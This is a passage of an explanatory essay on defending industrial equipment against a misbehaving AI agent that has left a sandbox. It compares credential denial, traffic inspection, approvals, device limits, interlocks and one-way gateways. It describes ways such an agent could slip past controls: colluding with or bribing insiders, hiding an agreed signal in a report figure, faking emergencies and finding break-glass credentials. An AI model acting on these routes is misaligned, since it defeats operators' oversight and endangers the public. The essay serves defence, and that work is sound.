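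The company can limit whom the agent may address, as well as the report's length and format. If the agent can send its report only to a fixed list of staff, it can't write to contractors or pretend to be the control room. The report could still contain a bad recommendation, so the company might bar engineers from changing a setting based on a report alone. Payment limits, which also restrict an agent's ability to buy access, make it harder to bribe an insider or hire a stranger, but they don't affect a person who helps for free.

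### Two people working together

Two-person approval fails if both people are dishonest, but the company can make it harder for them to end up on the same request by assigning approvers at random. Suppose ten engineers are allowed to approve a dangerous change and two of them are colluding. If the one who makes the request also picks the approver, the rule gives no protection. If the website picks one of the other nine at random, the accomplice gets the request only one time in nine.

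That holds for a single attempt. If refusals have no consequences, the engineer can keep trying, and after ten independent attempts the chance of reaching the accomplice at least once is 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, or about 69%. So somebody outside the group should look into every refused request. It would also help to choose approvers from different teams, or from a different employer when a contractor makes the request. If the allegations about TaskUs are right, a worker's own team leader would have been a bad choice of approver.

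Calling back through a known number doesn't help if the person who answers is the agent's accomplice. Separation of duties works unless the agent and the accomplice hold both of the separated powers between them. Recording can help identify the pair afterwards, provided neither can delete the recording, but it doesn't prevent the change. Limits on the agent's messages can be very weak if an insider already wants to help, because the two may need only one agreed signal, which could be an ordinary figure in a report.

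A fixed limit on pump speed would apply to both engineers, as long as neither can change it. This is the main reason not to depend on approvals for actions that are never safe.

### A flood at two in the morning

In an emergency, waiting for approval can do more harm than a wrong command. Suppose a storm is filling a drainage tank and the pump has to exceed its usual limit. The engineer on duty needs approval from a second person, who is asleep. If each of them can independently respond in time on 95% of nights, both can do so on about 90%. Requiring the second person's approval therefore raises the chance that the street floods from 5% to about 10%.

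The company could send the request to three possible approvers at once and accept the first answer. Under the same assumptions, the chance that the engineer and at least one approver respond rises to almost 95%. But this removes the protection that random selection gave against collusion, since an accomplice only has to answer first. A sensible compromise is to choose the approver at random for planned work, ask everyone only in an emergency, and then tell all of them who approved what.

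If nobody answers, one engineer should be able to override the rule. The override should apply to one pump for a short time, alert the managers immediately and lead to a review the next day. The company should decide in advance which actions the override allows, because stopping a machine isn't always safe. Stopping a drainage pump during a storm, for example, can cause a flood.

A deceiver can also exploit an override. An urgent message that the tank is about to overflow might persuade an honest engineer to skip the second approval. The engineer should check the tank's own level sensor, or telephone someone at the station, before believing the message. If the sensor and the message disagree and nobody is at the station, the engineer has to judge which is right, and the company should say beforehand which error it would rather accept.

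The other controls take less time. Session recording can start automatically without causing delays. A call to the control room takes a minute or two, although the contractor needs instructions for when the line is busy. Limits on messages could do harm if the reporting agent notices a dangerous reading on a Monday but its next report isn't due until Friday. The agent should have one additional channel for sending the control room a short alarm that names the pump and the reading and lets the staff decide what to do.

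## Combining the two defences and adding checks at the device

A third position is that defenders should not rely on either credential denial or traffic inspection alone, and that the last check should be at the machine. The reason is that a fixed speed limit works as well against an agent with a stolen token, or a contractor who has trusted a false email, as it does against two colluding engineers.

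The two defences tend to fail for different reasons. Credential denial fails when the company overlooks a credential, and inspection fails when a harmful command resembles a permitted one, so an agent facing both gets through only if both fail. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (January 2026) warns that if only one barrier separates an industrial device from an outside network, that barrier's failure gives an attacker complete access. Extra barriers also slow attackers down, though they might delay an AI agent less than a human. When decoy files stopped the destructive program at the large Polish heat and power plant, the attackers needed about 50 minutes to rebuild it and try again, according to IOActive's *Lessons from the Polish Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

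The argument for a check at the machine is that every command ends up there, whichever route it takes. A command for pump 2 may come through the monitoring website, a contractor's remote session or an engineer's keyboard, but it has to pass through the controller before the motor speeds up. A check at the controller can work from the pump's safe range alone, without establishing who sent the command or why. Engineers know that range much better than anyone knows what messages an agent might send.

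### What extra barriers cost

Critics reply that layers are expensive. After its July incident, OpenAI rebuilt its research sandboxes so that no single compromise should open a way to the internet. OpenAI says that securing and testing its research environments took substantial engineering effort and caused significant costs and delays. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. A water company has far less money than OpenAI. Even CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a US guide that favours layers, acknowledges that tools for tracking equipment may cost too much to install throughout an industrial network.

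Layers also block legitimate work. If three barriers each wrongly stop 1% of legitimate commands, and their mistakes are independent, about 3% of legitimate commands fail. CISA warns that careless blocking can interfere with operators' routines or with processes that keep people safe. An encrypted connection may also stop working if someone forgets to renew its certificate before it expires. For this reason, CISA generally considers it safer for devices to sign their messages without encrypting them. A signature shows who sent a command and that nobody has altered it, and the equipment can still read the command if the certificate has expired.

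CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable", so a company with strict barriers also needs an account that bypasses them. The credentials for that account are powerful, and an agent might find them. The NCSC recommends that any attempt to use such an account set off the security team's most serious alarm.

### A fault that disables both defences

A third objection is that the two defences may share a weakness. Suppose credential denial fails in 10% of an agent's attempts to operate a pump, and inspection misses 30% of the commands it should stop. If these failures are independent, 3% of attempts succeed (0.10 × 0.30).

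Suppose one proxy both holds the tokens and inspects the traffic. Anyone who takes over the proxy can use the tokens and switch off the filter. If this disables both defences in 5% of attempts, and 3% of the remaining attempts succeed, the overall success rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03, or about 7.9%. These figures are only illustrative, but they can be used to compare improvements.

| Arrangement | Attempts that succeed |
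|---|---|
| Independent defences, no shared fault | 3.0% |
| Shared fault in 5% of attempts | 7.9% |
| The same, but inspection misses 15% instead of 30% | 6.4% |
| Shared fault in 1% of attempts, inspection misses 30% | 4.0% |
| Shared fault in 5% of attempts, plus an independent limit at the pump that fails 10% of the time | 0.8% |

Halving the number of commands the filter misses helps less than separating the two jobs. Even a perfect filter would leave 5%, because the shared fault switches it off. The limit at the pump helps most, but the last row applies only to commands the limit is meant to stop. The limit does not prevent a harmful speed inside the permitted range.

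The defences can also fail together without sharing any equipment, because a command sent with a real engineer's token looks much like the engineer's own commands. If 10% of commands get past credential denial and inspection misses 60% of those, 6% succeed. A company should therefore test its filter on commands that carry valid credentials, since those are the ones the filter has to catch when credential denial fails.

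At each Polish wind and solar farm, one device served as both firewall and remote-access gateway, which made it a single point of failure. The farms often had separate internal networks, but according to CERT Polska, an administrator of that device could obtain an account with access to all of them, or change the settings to create one. Taking over the device therefore let the attackers defeat the login check, the barriers between the networks and the logging of their actions.

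### Separate systems and separate administrators

At pump 2, then, the proxy that adds the agent's token and the filter that checks commands in front of the controller should be separate machines. They should have different administrator accounts and preferably different software, so that one stolen password or one flaw doesn't disable both. The NCSC adds that a device which decrypts traffic to inspect it requires great trust, because an attacker who takes it over can read or alter that traffic. The company should keep the logs in a third place, where neither machine can change them.

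CISA applies the same reasoning to accounts and advises against connecting the system that manages office accounts to the one that manages accounts for industrial equipment. With the two systems separate, an agent that became an administrator of the water company's office network would still have no account at the pumping stations.

Separation conflicts with advice to centralize. IOActive recommends replacing the accounts stored on each Polish device with a central identity system, and the NCSC prefers one well-protected remote-access gateway to a separate entry point for each contractor. Central systems are easier to update and monitor, but a fault in one affects every site. The company can get most of the benefits of both approaches by centralizing each job on its own system. It might use one identity system for all its pumping stations and run the command filters separately.

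A small utility may have only one technician for everything. Separate accounts still protect it against a stolen password, but not against the technician's own mistakes. Such a utility has the most to gain from a limit that nobody can change without visiting the station.

### Limits in the controller

The simplest check at the device is a limit in the controller's program. The program rejects any requested speed below a minimum or above a maximum. For pressure and temperature, the controller reads sensors and slows or stops the equipment when a reading exceeds its limit.

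The controller often already has the tank level, unlike a filter on the network. An engineer can program it to refuse to start the pump when the tank is nearly empty, or to allow 80% only when the outlet valve is open. These rules prevent an agent from running the pump dry or bursting a pipe, as long as the sensors are accurate and the engineer has thought of the condition. They don't prevent wasteful or badly timed pumping within the limits. They also stop the company's own staff from exceeding the limits remotely, even in a storm when doing so might be right.

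Anyone who can change the software can remove the limits set in it. EPA's *U.S. Water Systems Should Strengthen Cybersecurity in Light of Middle East Activity* (2026) advises utilities to keep controllers in run mode to prevent remote modification. Run mode protects the limits, but engineers then have to visit the station to update the program. Some companies might instead set the maximum speed in the pump's drive, the device that supplies power to the motor. The drive needs protection too. During the attack on the smaller Polish heat and power plant, someone connected to the settings pages of two drives, and CERT Polska could not determine what, if anything, they changed.

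A limit, such as a maximum pump speed, also can't help when the attacker wants to stop the machine. Staff at the same plant reported that the attackers had put controllers into stop mode and set a password to keep them there.

### Hard-wired interlocks

A hard-wired interlock prevents an action through a physical circuit rather than software. For example, a pressure switch on the outlet pipe can cut power to pump 2's motor when the pressure gets too high. No message can change the threshold, so the interlock still works if an agent has taken over the controller. It can fail mechanically, for instance if the switch sticks, so somebody has to test it.

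The interlock rules out some remote repairs. If it must be reset on site, a false alarm at night leaves the pump off until someone arrives. Engineers also can't raise its threshold from the office for an unusual job.

Many plants use a separate safety controller when protection is too complicated for a few switches. CISA recommends isolating safety systems from ordinary control systems. This matters because a safety controller runs software that attackers can target, as they did with the Trisis malware. If both controllers accept commands from the same network and administrator, they may share a fault like the one in the calculation.

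### A local switch for remote operation

Some machines have a switch on the control panel for choosing local or remote operation. In the local position, the machine ignores commands from the network, even those with valid credentials. This also blocks new speed settings, which the run switch does not block.

The local switch prevents all remote operation while it is off. It suits a machine that needs remote control only occasionally, such as one that a contractor adjusts twice a year. Someone at the site turns remote operation on for the appointment and off afterwards, and a timer can turn it off if they forget. An agent with the contractor's password could then operate the machine only during the appointment. The switch gives no protection if staff leave it on permanently, and it does not suit a drainage pump that must start remotely at night. A dishonest or deceived person at the site can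 also turn it on.

### One-way gateways

A one-way gateway, or data diode, lets data leave a network and physically prevents anything from coming back. It typically has a light source on one side and only a light detector on the other. A mistake in the settings can't reverse the direction, which is its main advantage over a firewall.

This suits the weekly electricity report well. The pumping stations could send their readings through a one-way gateway to a database on the company's office network, and the agent could read the database instead of the monitoring website. The NCSC recommends a similar arrangement for sharing industrial data. Even an agent with full control of the database could not send a command back through the gateway. But the agent could still put a false recommendation in the report, and an engineer could act on it.

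The one-way gateway blocks all remote control over that connection, as well as remote repairs and software updates. The NCSC advises against adding a second diode in the opposite direction and joining the two with software to allow two-way traffic, because security would then depend on that software again.

A one-way gateway also protects only the connection it is on. The grid operator in Poland required a serial link, a simple point-to-point cable, between its mobile router and the wind farm's controller, to make it harder for an attacker at the farm to reach the operator's network. The farm complied, but the requirement did not cover the ordinary network port that the router had for its settings page. According to CERT Polska, the attackers used that port to get onto the private mobile network and from there reached the heat and power plant. Before relying on a one-way gateway, the water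 company should look for modems and spare network ports that bypass it.

### What official guidance asks for

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the guidance most directly about AI. US agencies wrote it with counterparts in Australia and five other countries. It says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" at industrial sites. It recommends limiting how much AI can control equipment without a person involved, and sending data out to the AI instead of giving it lasting access to the control network. The guidance covers AI that a company chose to install, so applying it to an agent that leaves a sandbox is an inference.

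The main documents put identity in different places:

- CISA wants logs to record the AI system under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. The water company's website would fall short of this if it passed on the agent's commands under its own name.
- The NCSC concentrates on the boundary of the control network. People who connect from outside should need a second factor, and both people and machines should have only the permissions their work requires. It also wants authentication inside the control network, where an attacker might otherwise send false commands.
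- IEC 62443, the main international standard for industrial security, makes identifying and authenticating users the first of seven basic requirements, followed by control over what each user may do.

The standard has four security levels. According to O'Reilly's *Appendix 5 Additions to the IEC 62433 Standard*, every level requires a system to identify human users, but only the upper three require it to identify software and devices. An agent is software, so a site could meet the lowest level without being able to tell which program sent a command.

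The documents also give monitoring different roles. In its AI guidance, CISA asks operators to record the AI system's inputs and outputs, track the data it sends elsewhere, and define safe operating limits for the equipment. The NCSC calls monitoring the "last line of defence". It suggests checking messages against a list of expected forms and values, including directly in front of controllers, and says alarms on unusual behaviour must not replace controls that disable unused commands. This is consistent with using fixed rules for blocking and statistical detectors only for alerts.

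The fifth and sixth requirements of IEC 62443 cover restrictions on data flow and timely response to events. An owner divides the site into zones of equipment with similar risks, then gives each zone and each connection between zones a target level for each of the seven requirements. In one of IEC's examples, a zone has level 3 for identity and for control over users' actions, level 2 for data flow and level 1 for response to events. The example illustrates the method and is not a recommended balance, but it shows that an owner can rely more on credentials than on monitoring and still follow the standard if the risk assessment supports that choice.

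If an old controller can't check credentials, the standard also allows the owner to use what IEC calls a compensating countermeasure, such as a gateway that checks them for it. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2019) applies the same seven requirements to individual components, so a buyer can ask for a controller that checks credentials itself.

All this guidance supports layering defences, but none of it measures how much each layer reduces the risk or establishes what an operator with a limited budget should do first.

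### What to fund first in four settings

The answer depends mostly on whether the agent needs to operate anything, and on who is available to respond to an alarm.

| Setting | Fund first | Why | Check at the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation sandbox that needs no devices | Traffic inspection in its simplest form: block all egress and report every attempt | No legitimate traffic to interrupt, and the agent may find or create credentials if it gets out | None that the sandbox's operator controls |
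| Home assistant | Credential denial: an account limited to chosen devices | Few households can maintain a filter or investigate alarms | Built-in temperature cut-outs; no remote unlocking |
| Laboratory robot the agent must operate | Traffic inspection: check each job and command before the robot acts | The agent needs permission to move the robot, so withholding it would end the work | Speed and force limits, a door interlock and a local enabling switch |
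| Unstaffed substation | Credential denial: unique accounts and a second factor for remote access | Few people need access, and nobody is there to respond to an alarm | Separate protection equipment that isolates faults automatically |

The evaluation sandbox is the easiest case. Staff can install any software the agents need before the run, so the normal number of connections is zero and any outgoing message is suspicious. This almost eliminates the base-rate problem.

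A household depends heavily on the vendor. The owner can give the assistant an account that controls the lights but not the front door, but this works only if the vendor's servers enforce that limit, and DJI's did not. If nobody needs to operate a lock or heater from outside the home, it is safer not to connect it to the vendor's cloud.

For the laboratory robot, the limits on the arm should come before either defence, because they also protect people nearby from ordinary programming errors. They can't detect when the robot is about to mix two chemicals that react violently, because each movement may be normal. The filter therefore has to check the whole experiment against a list of permitted materials and steps before the robot starts. Approving each action separately would miss the combination. A scientist can turn on the enabling switch for each session, which is a small inconvenience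 in a laboratory where someone is usually present.

The substation is harder because the grid operator needs remote control every day. A one-way gateway on the control link would block remote control, and a local switch would require sending someone to the site for each operation. Good credentials are the best first purchase if the equipment can check them; otherwise, the money should go to a gateway that can. The owner may also have to change its contracts. After the Polish attacks, US agencies urged operators to require installers and suppliers to enforce password changes, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*.

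The owner of an unstaffed site should also budget for recovery. At the smaller Polish plant, the attack became apparent at about 7:00 a.m., and staff began restoring the controllers at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network. Staff could do this because they were on site and had backups of the controllers' programs. Somebody would first have to drive to an unstaffed substation, so its owner should keep tested backups and spare controllers close by.
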